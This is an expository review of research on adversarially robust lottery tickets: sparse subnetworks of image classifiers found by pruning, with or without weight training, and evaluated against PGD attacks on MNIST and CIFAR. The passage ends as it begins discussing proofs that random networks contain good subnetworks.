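# Adversarially robust lottery tickets: sparse subnetworks found with and without training the weights

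## Background: masks, lottery tickets and adversarial robustness

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable values called weights. Training normally means adjusting these weights, but deleting some of them and leaving the rest unchanged also changes what the network does. A mask records which weights to keep, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. The remaining weights form a subnetwork of the full, or dense, network.

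Engineers have long used masks, which select the weights to keep, to shrink networks after training. In 2019 two groups showed that the right mask over random, untrained weights gives a network that classifies images well. Researchers studying adversarially robust lottery tickets ask whether the choice of weights can also make a network difficult to fool with maliciously altered inputs, and whether the weights must be trained as well. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) asked: "Can we find robust subnetworks within randomly initialized networks without any training"? If so, a network can be made robust without the standard defence, which trains the weights on altered inputs and takes considerable computation.

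Most of the experiments use image classifiers and one of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one and yet draws a wrong answer from the network. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) traced the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions, and gave a cheap recipe for exploiting it, the fast gradient sign method. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises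 the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

That single step is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way reached 99.2% accuracy on unmodified digits and 6.4% on digits altered like this.

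The perturbation limit, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. In most work on CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, where 255 is the full brightness range, and this is often written as $\epsilon = 8$. On MNIST the usual limit is 0.3 of the full range, nearly ten times as much, which is feasible because the images are plain black-and-white digits. A figure for robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) is therefore hard to interpret without the limit and the name of the attack. Robustness in this literature means accuracy under the worst perturbation within the limit, not under natural corruption such as fog, blur or sensor noise.

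One step is a crude search for the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller ones. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta$ within the limit, computes the gradient at the altered image, moves each pixel by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips any pixel that has strayed beyond the limit:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

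PGD-20 is this attack with 20 steps. Using more steps lowered accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. At $\epsilon = 8$, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that these attacks missed.

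Mądry and colleagues tested how loose the bound is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence covers only the networks they tried. PGD can still overestimate robustness when a network's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples (gradient masking), so later work also reports results for AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

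### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimization over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the defender's. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network to get a batch of altered images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on them. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction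 for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for modern networks, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training is slow because every update needs several extra gradient computations. Fu and colleagues put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of attack steps. It also lowers natural accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

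### Pruning and masks

Pruning a network means multiplying its weights $\theta$, entry by entry, by a mask $m$, so that $m \odot \theta$ is zero wherever the mask is zero. If the dense network has $N$ weights and the mask keeps $k$ of them, the remaining ratio is $k/N$ and the sparsity is $1 - k/N$, so a remaining ratio of 5% is 95% sparsity. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole channels, rows or blocks. Ordinary hardware can exploit structured pruning more easily, but structured pruning leaves less freedom in choosing which weights to remove.

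The most common way to choose a mask is to train the network and drop the weights of smallest magnitude. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) starts from the finding that such techniques can remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without loss of accuracy. Researchers still trained the large network first because they had found that sparse networks trained from scratch learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

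### The two lottery ticket hypotheses

Frankle and Carbin's answer was that earlier attempts had thrown away the wrong thing. They kept the mask *and* the original random values of the surviving weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Initialize a dense network with random weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train it.
3. Remove a percentage of the weights, the smallest ones, which gives a mask $m$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.

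The result is the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, ready to be trained on its own. Iterative magnitude pruning repeats this cycle, removing a small fraction of the weights each time, and works better than removing many weights at once. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds.

Suppose the dense network reaches its lowest validation loss after $j$ training steps, with test accuracy $a$. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that there is a mask $m$, keeping far fewer than all the weights, such that $m \odot \theta_0$ trained alone reaches its own lowest validation loss after $j' \le j$ steps, with accuracy $a' \ge a$. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its initial weights are lucky. To test the role of the initial weights, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights. On a small fully connected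 MNIST network, winning tickets kept up with the dense network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained, while the reinitialized subnetworks fell behind once about 21% remained.

The strong version came out of an attempt to explain these results. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) noticed that most of the weights a magnitude mask sets to zero were already moving towards zero during training. Masking moves them the rest of the way, so applying the mask is itself a kind of training. If that is right, a mask should improve a network whose weights are still at their random starting values. An untrained MNIST network gets about 10% accuracy by chance. Applying a magnitude mask taken from a trained copy, with no other change, raised this to nearly 40%.

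They then optimized the masks directly by gradient descent while the weights stayed frozen. Their best variant rescaled the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones and replaced each random value with a constant of the same sign. With it, masked networks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights of the same architectures gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, generalized this into the conjecture that a sufficiently large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, without any change to its weights, is as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. Their search method, edge-popup, scores each frozen weight and keeps those with the highest scores. They used it to find a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was smaller than a trained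 ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet. Other researchers later proved versions of the conjecture, and Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, treat the existence of strong tickets as settled and finding them as the remaining difficulty.

Training changes a winning ticket's weights and keeps its mask fixed, whereas the search for a strong ticket changes the mask and keeps the weights fixed. A winning ticket has to match the dense network it came from. A strong ticket, as Ramanujan and colleagues framed it, has to match a trained network of its own size, and finding one may require a much larger random network. Strong tickets are "untrained" only in the sense that their weights never change. The search for one still uses labelled data, a loss and thousands of gradient steps, much as training does.

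### Three routes to a robust subnetwork

Both hypotheses concern accuracy on unmodified inputs. To ask the same about robustness, put the masked weights into the adversarial training objective:

$$R(m, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(m \odot \theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

There are then two things to optimize, $m$ and $\theta$, and the experiments differ in which one they vary and what they hold still.

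| When the weights are trained | What is optimized for robustness | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| After pruning (winning tickets) | The weights, from their original initial values, with the mask fixed | The subnetwork matches the adversarially trained dense network in natural and robust accuracy |
| Never (robust scratch tickets) | The mask, with random weights frozen | The subnetwork is as robust as an adversarially trained network of similar size |
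| Before the mask search (robust trained tickets) | The mask, with trained weights frozen | The subnetwork is robust with no further training, even where the dense network was not |

Papers differ on what a subnetwork must achieve to count as a robust lottery ticket. For weights trained after pruning, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022), which studies language models, states a "robust lottery ticket hypothesis" under which the subnetwork must match the full model's performance and exceed its robustness with the same training protocol.

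Fu and colleagues leave the weights untrained and minimize $R$ over masks that keep at most $k$ of them. They call the resulting subnetwork a robust scratch ticket. A positive result would show that robust subnetworks exist at random initialization, but it would not by itself reduce the computation needed to obtain robustness, because every step of the search still runs PGD.

The search in trained networks uses the same formula with trained weights in place of random ones. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, developed it mainly as a compression method that trains the surviving weights further after the mask search. They also tried training the dense network for ordinary accuracy, then searching it for a robust subnetwork without further training. Fu and colleagues call such subnetworks natural or adversarial robust trained tickets, depending on how the dense network was trained.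 The two should be judged separately because an adversarially trained network is already robust before pruning, and the mask only has to preserve that robustness. An ordinarily trained network usually has robust accuracy near zero, so if one of its subnetworks resists attack, its robustness comes from the mask.

### Why the answer was not obvious

Robust classifiers seemed to need more weights than ordinary ones, and pruning removes weights, so there was good reason to expect all three routes to fail.

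Mądry and colleagues illustrated why a robust classifier may need a larger network with two classes of points on a plane that a straight line can separate. A small square around each point contains the perturbations available to the attacker, and a robust boundary must keep every square wholly on the correct side. The straight line may cut through some squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend much more. A network too small to represent that boundary may learn something worse than a slightly inaccurate version of it. In their experiments, small networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

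Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, measured how adversarial training depends on network width. Their smallest MNIST network reached 98.25% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, which is what a network that always gives the same answer would score. Doubling the width of every layer did not change this. At four times the original width, with roughly fifteen times as many weights, adversarial training gave 98.15% natural and 91.38% robust accuracy. The change was gradual for a residual network on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 34.40% to 49.31% as the width grew sixteenfold. They also found fewer near-zero weights in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, which suggests that there is less to prune.

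Later work at much larger scale supports this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 million to 316 million weights. Robustness kept improving with model size and data, but slowly. The best model got 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8$, on a dataset where accuracy on clean images is close to 100%.

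However, the same MNIST experiments show that limited capacity doesn't fully explain why the smallest network failed. Ye and colleagues started with a network four times as wide and pruned it to the size of the smallest one during adversarial training. The pruned network had 96.22% natural and 89.41% robust accuracy, so the small architecture could hold a robust classifier even though adversarial training from scratch had failed to find one. Their explanation was that small networks get stuck at a poor solution that larger ones escape. What a sparse subnetwork can do therefore depends a good deal on how it is obtained, as well as on how many weights it has.

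## Iterative magnitude pruning under adversarial training

The most direct way to search for a robust winning ticket is to run Frankle and Carbin's iterative magnitude pruning with adversarial training instead of ordinary training. Five groups tried this or something close to it in 2019 and 2020, and they disagreed about whether robust winning tickets exist.

### The algorithm

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, set out the adversarial version in these steps:

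1. Give the dense network random weights $\theta_0$ and a mask $m_0$ that keeps all of them.
2. Train the masked network $m_{k-1} \odot \theta_0$ adversarially, running PGD against it before each update.
3. Remove the smallest $p$% of the weights, which gives a new mask $m_k$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ rounds are complete.

The output is $m_K \odot \theta_0$, which one then trains adversarially and compares with the dense network. Step 3 uses only the magnitudes of the weights, so the attack affects the mask only by changing those magnitudes during adversarial training.

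In the standard procedure, each round removes a fraction $p$ of the weights that are still present. After $r$ rounds the remaining ratio is

$$(1-p)^r$$

With 20% removed per round, ten rounds leave $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about 10.7% of the weights. Getting down to 5% takes fourteen rounds.

A ten-round search and the final training require eleven adversarial training runs. Gilles (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, an MIT master's thesis, estimates that training against an $n$-step PGD attack takes about $n+2$ times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten attack steps, the eleven runs therefore take about as much computation as 130 ordinary training runs. This method produces a small network but doesn't save training time.

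### Narrow networks with inherited weights

Ye and colleagues were the first of these groups to report a negative result. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with $2w$ and $4w$ filters, and a fully connected hidden layer of $64w$ units, where $w$ sets the network's width. Adversarial training from scratch failed at $w = 1$ and $w = 2$. If the lottery ticket hypothesis held in this setting, good initial weights should allow these small networks to train successfully. To test this, they gave a narrow network initial weights inherited from a wider one and trained it against a 40-step PGD attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Each cell below gives natural and then robust accuracy in percent, and "collapsed" marks a network stuck at 11.35% on both.

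| Source of the initial weights | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random values | collapsed | collapsed | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.85 / 93.51 |
| Network of width 2 | collapsed | – | – | – |
| Network of width 4 | collapsed | collapsed | – | – |
| Network of width 8 | collapsed | 97.36 / 90.19 | 98.64 / 94.66 | – |
| Network of width 16 | collapsed | collapsed | 98.42 / 91.63 | 98.96 / 95.49 |

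Six of the ten networks with inherited weights collapsed. Three of the four successes were at widths where fresh random weights also work. The other seven networks had widths of 1 or 2, where inheritance could have prevented collapse. It did so once, when a network of width 2 took its weights from one of width 8.

That one success may have been luck. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the width-1 network with seven ways of initializing the weights, several optimizers and ten random seeds each. Only two combinations avoided the collapse, one of them in just one of ten runs. Pruning during adversarial training was much more reliable. Pruning from width 4 to width 2 this way gave 97.68% natural and 91.77% robust accuracy, compared with 11.35% for inherited weights.

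Ye and colleagues concluded only that the hypothesis needs more careful study under adversarial training. Their experiment also tests something narrower than the hypothesis. Its small networks are dense ones with fewer filters and units, and every layer shrinks by the same factor. A winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense keeps particular weights scattered through a network of the original width. The experiment does no pruning and applies no mask to individual weights, so it never constructs such a ticket.

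### Reports of robust winning tickets

Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues (2019), in *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, ran iterative pruning with adversarial training and reported finding tickets in simple models that kept their robustness. The computation required limited them to small fully connected networks. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, tested their method on MNIST. Robust accuracy was 60.14% with 51.3% of the weights left (about three rounds at 20% per round), 57.60% with 8.7% left (about eleven rounds), and 38.23% with 1.8% left. The sparsest subnetwork still classified 92.67% of unmodified digits correctly, so it had not collapsed as Ye and colleagues' narrow networks did.

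Wang and colleagues used larger networks and harder images, training the standard image classifiers ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which is similar but has a hundred classes. They trained against PGD-10 and measured robust accuracy under PGD-100, both at $\epsilon = 8$. The table again gives natural and then robust accuracy in percent.

| Weights removed | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 |
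|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 82.84 / 49.40 | 78.57 / 44.68 | 50.50 / 21.13 | 44.44 / 18.86 |
| 30% | 84.29 / 45.54 | 80.90 / 45.58 | 50.62 / 21.72 | 42.21 / 19.16 |
| 60% | 84.03 / 47.99 | 80.05 / 45.56 | 52.68 / 21.54 | 42.65 / 19.12 |
| 80% | 81.41 / 48.19 | 79.30 / 45.16 | 52.23 / 20.80 | 45.90 / 18.93 |
| 90% | 70.29 / 47.36 | 78.87 / 45.15 | 49.43 / 21.27 | 45.76 / 18.89 |
| 95% | 70.29 / 39.35 | 68.48 / 40.10 | – | – |

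VGG16 gave the clearest positive result, matching the dense network on both measures and both datasets with 90% of its weights removed. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 never quite matched the dense network's robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues report no noticeable loss up to 80% sparsity, but the gap is 1.2 points at 80% and 3.9 points at 30%. Removing few weights should hurt less than removing many, so differences of a few points here are probably noise. The repeated 70.29% in the last two rows looks like a misprint.

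Finding these tickets also took much less training than the standard procedure. Wang and colleagues trained for just one epoch (one pass through the data) before each pruning, and they calculated the share to remove from the original number of weights, not the number remaining. Three rounds at 20% therefore removed 60% of the weights, instead of the 48.8% given by the compounding formula. The search took three or four of the 240 total epochs.

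They also offer a theoretical reason why sparsity might help. Let $g_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$ and $\hat y$ the class with the highest score. The decision cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

$$\min_{k \neq \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

where $L_k$ limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change near $x$. Wang and colleagues show that $L_k$ is at most a product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, so a network with fewer or smaller weights has a lower ceiling on $L_k$. A low ceiling is only weak evidence of robustness, though. The product can lie far above the true value of $L_k$, and the survivors may grow during retraining and undo the effect of removing the others.

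### Does global pruning explain the disagreement?

Wang and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with Ye and colleagues to how weights are ranked for removal. Layer-wise pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer. Global pruning ranks all the weights in the network together, so some layers can lose nearly all their weights while others stay almost intact. The choice matters because layers differ so much in size. The first layer of VGG16 has 1,728 weights, while its largest layers have over two million each. Removing 90% from every layer leaves about 173 weights in the first, and all the information the network uses about an image has to pass through them.

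The mechanism is plausible, and Wang and colleagues compared layer-wise and global rankings directly, though with a different procedure. They trained a dense network adversarially, pruned it once, kept the remaining weights at their *trained* values and trained again. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, VGG16 reached 72.10% natural and 41.98% robust accuracy with layer-wise pruning, against 79.83% and 44.36% with global pruning. For ResNet18, robust accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and at 60% sparsity VGG16's robustness was nearly the same with both rankings.

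Layer-wise pruning reduces accuracy somewhat at high sparsity, but it doesn't cause the collapse that Ye and colleagues saw in their networks. Those networks were also far smaller. The width-1 MNIST network has about 13,000 weights, while a VGG16 with 90% removed still has about 1.5 million. If small networks collapse because they get stuck, as Ye and colleagues suggested, a subnetwork with over a million weights may avoid this however its weights are ranked. Isolating the effect of the ranking would require pruning the wide MNIST networks globally to the size of the ones that failed. Cosentino and colleagues' subnetworks come closest to this, because they are also sparse MNIST networks.

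A second, more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues do not report Frankle and Carbin's control, new initial weights under the same mask, for their winning tickets. They did try fresh random weights with masks from one-shot pruning. On VGG16 at 60% sparsity, the globally chosen mask gave 80.23% natural and 45.22% robust accuracy with random weights, compared with 80.26% and 43.51% with inherited trained weights. At least in that case, the particular weights seem not to have been needed. These results are good evidence that sparse networks can train to the robustness of dense ones on these datasets, but weak evidence that they need their original initial weights to do so.

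Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and found the same kind of disagreement across the wider pruning literature. They point to differences between studies, including whether they retrain the network after pruning and whether they compare the pruned network with a dense one of the same capacity or a larger one. Ye and colleagues' narrow networks and Wang and colleagues' tickets differ in much the same way.

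### Rewinding to an early epoch

Gilles had another explanation for the negative result, which was that Ye and colleagues had reset the surviving weights only to their initial values. In larger networks, pruning often finds no winning tickets this way, but does find them when the weights are reset to their values from slightly later in training. Frankle and Carbin call this rewinding.

In the thesis, Gilles trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, removed the smallest-magnitude weights across the whole network in one step, reset the remaining weights to their values at epoch 8, and trained them again. A subnetwork counts as matching if its accuracy under attack reaches that of the dense network. Gilles tested subnetworks that kept from 64% down to 3% of the weights, using a small ResNet-20 and a version eight times as wide, which has about 64 times as many weights. As a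 control, Gilles removed weights at random at the same epoch.

The smallest matching subnetworks kept 26% of the weights in ResNet-20 and 4% in the wide network. When weights were removed at random, the subnetworks stopped matching much sooner. The 26% and 4% figures were the same for ordinary training and for every strength of attack, with two exceptions. Training against a one-step attack gave no matching subnetworks, and training against a two-step attack gave one that kept 3% of the wide network's weights. Gilles found no sign that the smallest tickets were larger for robust classifiers, which one would expect if these classifiers needed more weights. The wide network's 4% ticket still has about two and a half times as many weights as all of ResNet-20, so pruning does not remove all of the additional capacity.

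Wang and colleagues did see accuracy drop at lower sparsity under adversarial training. They cite thresholds of about 80%, compared with 88.2% for ResNet18 and 92% for VGG16 under ordinary training. For ResNet18, that means keeping roughly 20% of the weights instead of 12%. Gilles could easily have missed a gap of that size in the thesis, because each setting had only two runs and the fraction of remaining weights shrank by about a third from one setting to the next.

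The absolute robustness figures in the thesis are harder to use. Gilles set the perturbation limit at 0.1 of the pixel range, which is 25.5/255 and about three times the usual limit, and acknowledged this as a mistake found too late to correct. The dense networks still scored around 40% under the stronger attacks, not far below what similar networks score at $\epsilon = 8/255$, so the attack was probably weak. Its steps added up to no more than the limit, whereas Mądry and colleagues recommend steps two and a half times as large. It also pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, so attacking an image that the network already got wrong could correct the prediction. The dense and sparse networks faced the same attack, so the comparison between them is more informative than their absolute scores.

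Rewinding does not explain the MNIST failures very well either. Frankle and Carbin found tickets at initialization in small MNIST networks, and Wang and colleagues reset to initial values on CIFAR-10 and still matched the dense VGG16. Gilles bases the case for epoch 8 on a preliminary comparison at $\epsilon = 76.5$ with a one-step attack, and notes that gradient masking may have affected results in this setting.

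### Cheaper searches

Gilles needed a complete adversarial training run before knowing which weights to keep. In *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for a mask that would save more training time than it took to find. They found that some winning tickets learn much faster than others, and called the faster ones boosting tickets. Their method prunes a network that is only weakly robust, then trains the resulting subnetwork adversarially from its initial weights, stopping sooner because the subnetwork learns faster. This cut the total time of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by up to 49%.

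Li and colleagues found boosting tickets only with a carefully chosen learning rate, pruning ratio and model capacity. Gilles objected that each new architecture or attack needs its own long search over learning-rate schedules, which could easily use up the time that boosting tickets save. Wang and colleagues found that the same few-shot pruning did no better than iterative pruning in their own setting. The dependence on capacity suggests another reason for Ye and colleagues' result, since their smallest networks had very little capacity.

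Wang and colleagues used a ticket as a starting point for training the dense network, a method they call inverse weights inheritance. They trained the ticket for 120 epochs, copied its weights back into the full network, reset the pruned weights to their initial values, and trained everything for another 45 epochs. With a ticket that kept 10% of VGG16, the final dense network reached 80.74% natural and 47.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.57% and 44.68% for a dense network trained for 240 epochs. ResNet18 did not improve with this method, reaching 81.68% and 49.03%, slightly below its baseline. The method can shorten training, but it produces a full-sized network.

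Wang and colleagues' one-epoch rounds suggested that masks could be found before adversarial training had finished. Later, *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) took masks from early in adversarial training, and *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* applied the idea to language models.

### Matching the dynamics of adversarial training

Shi and colleagues skip the preliminary training. They choose the mask at initialization so that the sparse network will learn in the same way as the dense one. If the two networks' outputs follow the same path throughout adversarial training, the networks end up equally robust.

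To make this precise, they write down how the outputs change as training proceeds. Let $f_t(X)$ be the network's outputs on the $N$ training images $X$ at time $t$, $\tilde X_t$ the attacked versions of those images, and $Y$ the correct labels. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$ so small that training is effectively continuous,

$$\frac{d f_t(X)}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\, \Theta_t(X, \tilde X_t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde X_t) - Y\big)$$

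The last factor is the network's current error on the attacked images. The matrix in front of it is

$$\Theta_t(X, \tilde X_t) = \nabla_\theta f_t(X)\, \nabla_\theta f_t(\tilde X_t)^{T}$$

Each entry of Shi and colleagues' mixed tangent kernel measures how far a gradient step on one attacked image moves the network's output on one clean image. They call the kernel "mixed" because it pairs clean images with attacked ones. In ordinary training, both images are clean, and the matrix is the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for analysing very wide networks.

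Two networks whose kernels and outputs agree at every moment will follow the same path. Enforcing this throughout training would be impractical, so Shi and colleagues enforce it only at the start, on the grounds that the starting conditions largely determine what follows. With the superscript $s$ for the sparse network, the search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\big\| f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X_0) - f^{s}_{m \odot \theta_0}(\tilde X_0^{s}) \big\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\| \Theta_0(X, \tilde X_0) - \Theta_0^{s}(X, \tilde X_0^{s}) \big\|_F^2$$

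over masks $m$. The first term compares the two networks' outputs, each on images attacked specifically for it. The second compares their kernels entry by entry, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so the search adjusts a temporary copy of the weights instead and resets the mask every few steps to keep the largest of them. At the end it discards the copy, applies the mask to the original $\theta_0$, and trains the result adversarially from scratch.

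Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart the two networks can drift. If $\alpha^2$ is the smallest value the objective reaches and $C$ is a constant that depends on how sharply the outputs vary with the input, then throughout training

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| f_t(x) - f_t^{s}(x) \|^2 \le 4(\alpha + 4C\epsilon)^2$$

The theorem shows that a subnetwork whose mask has small $\alpha$ stays close to the dense network, but it doesn't guarantee that a sparse mask with small $\alpha$ exists. This is weaker than the theoretical verification of the lottery ticket hypothesis under adversarial training that the paper claims. Even if the two networks match perfectly at the start, the bound still allows a gap of $64C^2\epsilon^2$. The theorem also assumes very wide, fully connected networks. The evidence that good sparse masks exist comes from the experiments.

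On MNIST, Shi and colleagues compared their masks with Cosentino and colleagues' version of iterative pruning. They used fully connected networks, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and a 100-step attack. The dense network had 98.96% natural accuracy and 91.14% robust accuracy.

| Remaining ratio | Natural accuracy, iterative pruning | Natural accuracy, matched dynamics | Robust accuracy, iterative pruning | Robust accuracy, matched dynamics |
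|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 98.07 | 99.13 | 60.14 | 91.21 |
| 16.9% | 97.73 | 96.58 | 59.91 | 89.30 |
| 8.7% | 97.20 | 94.48 | 57.60 | 87.51 |
| 3.6% | 95.58 | 91.74 | 48.81 | 83.60 |
| 1.8% | 92.67 | 87.69 | 38.23 | 78.66 |

The advantage in robust accuracy is 40 points at the lowest ratio, but some of it probably does not come from the masks. The gap is already 31 points with half the weights in place, where almost any mask should work, which suggests that the two groups' training recipes differed in strength. Iterative pruning also kept higher natural accuracy at every ratio below 51.3%, by up to five points. The matched-dynamics subnetworks equal the dense network on both measures only at 51.3%, so the sparser ones are not winning tickets by the strict definition.

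A comparison with random masks is more convincing because the training recipe is the same. On a convolutional MNIST network, a mask from Shi and colleagues' search that kept 1% of the weights gave higher robust accuracy than a random mask that kept 3%. Their subnetwork with 3% of the weights reached about 98% natural and 96% robust accuracy, close to the dense network.

The kernel takes a lot of computation because it has an entry for every pair of images and outputs, so for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues kept only its diagonal. Their subnetworks reached 46.68% robust accuracy with 10% of the weights and 45.87% with 5%. They compare these results with Wang and colleagues' winning tickets, but appear to have copied those two figures in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues reported 45.15% with 10% of the weights and 40.10% with 5%. With the order corrected, matching the dynamics gains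 1.5 points with 10% of the weights and 5.8 points with 5%. This pattern makes more sense, since the choice of weights should matter most when few remain. All of these accuracies were measured against PGD rather than AutoAttack.

### What a ticket preserves

Researchers have since studied what a good mask retains from the dense network in ordinary winning tickets. They measured only natural accuracy, so their results can suggest an interpretation of the adversarial results but cannot confirm it.

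One line of this research tests whether a mask picks out particular weights or only sets how many to keep in each layer. The test shuffles the mask within each layer or draws new initial weights. A winning ticket performs worse after either change because, as Frankle and Carbin found, it relies on both its structure and its initialization. Several fast methods that choose masks before training fail this test. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) attribute the failure to scoring each weight separately and ignoring how weights interact.

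This suggests a different reading of Wang and colleagues' diagnosis, because global and layer-wise pruning differ precisely in how many weights they leave in each layer. Weights also have little time to move in a single epoch of training, so the masks may reflect the initial magnitudes more than anything learned from attacked images. Since the VGG16 mask did just as well on fresh random weights, Wang and colleagues may have found good proportions between layers rather than lucky weights. Shuffling their masks within each layer would settle the question.

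*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Jain, 2025) starts from the finding that a ticket's mask does not work with other random initializations. If this also holds for robust tickets, a mask is useful only with its original initial weights, so one adversarial search cannot supply a mask for many later training runs with different initializations.

Arora and Teuscher's own method resembles that of Shi and colleagues. They freeze the weights at a point early in training and learn a probability of keeping each one. They learn these probabilities by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the sparse and dense networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10, with 1.44% of a ResNet-20's weights left, their method reached 80.26% natural accuracy in 320 epochs of computation, while iterative pruning with rewinding reached 80.90%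 in 3,058 epochs. With 0.7% left, their method reached 74.0% in about eight minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95 minutes for iterative pruning.

These results make it more credible that matching the dense network is a good way to choose a mask, and they suggest that Shi and colleagues might not have needed the computationally demanding kernel term. They do not show that robustness would survive, because Arora and Teuscher match outputs only on clean images, and two networks can give the same outputs on every clean image but different outputs on attacked ones. Shi and colleagues' first term compares outputs on attacked images, so the obvious next experiment is to use the newer search with a similar objective.

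## Why a random network should contain a robust subnetwork

A strong ticket's weights never change, so any robustness it has must come from the mask. Fu and colleagues use experiments to support their claim that such robust subnetworks exist, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect them. A mask can turn a large enough random network into a close copy of any smaller network, and a close enough copy of a robust network is robust too. Three groups proved versions of the first statement in 2020, and the second can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

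### Finding a match for each weight

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof, for networks with the ReLU activation, $\sigma(a) = \max(a, 0)$. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

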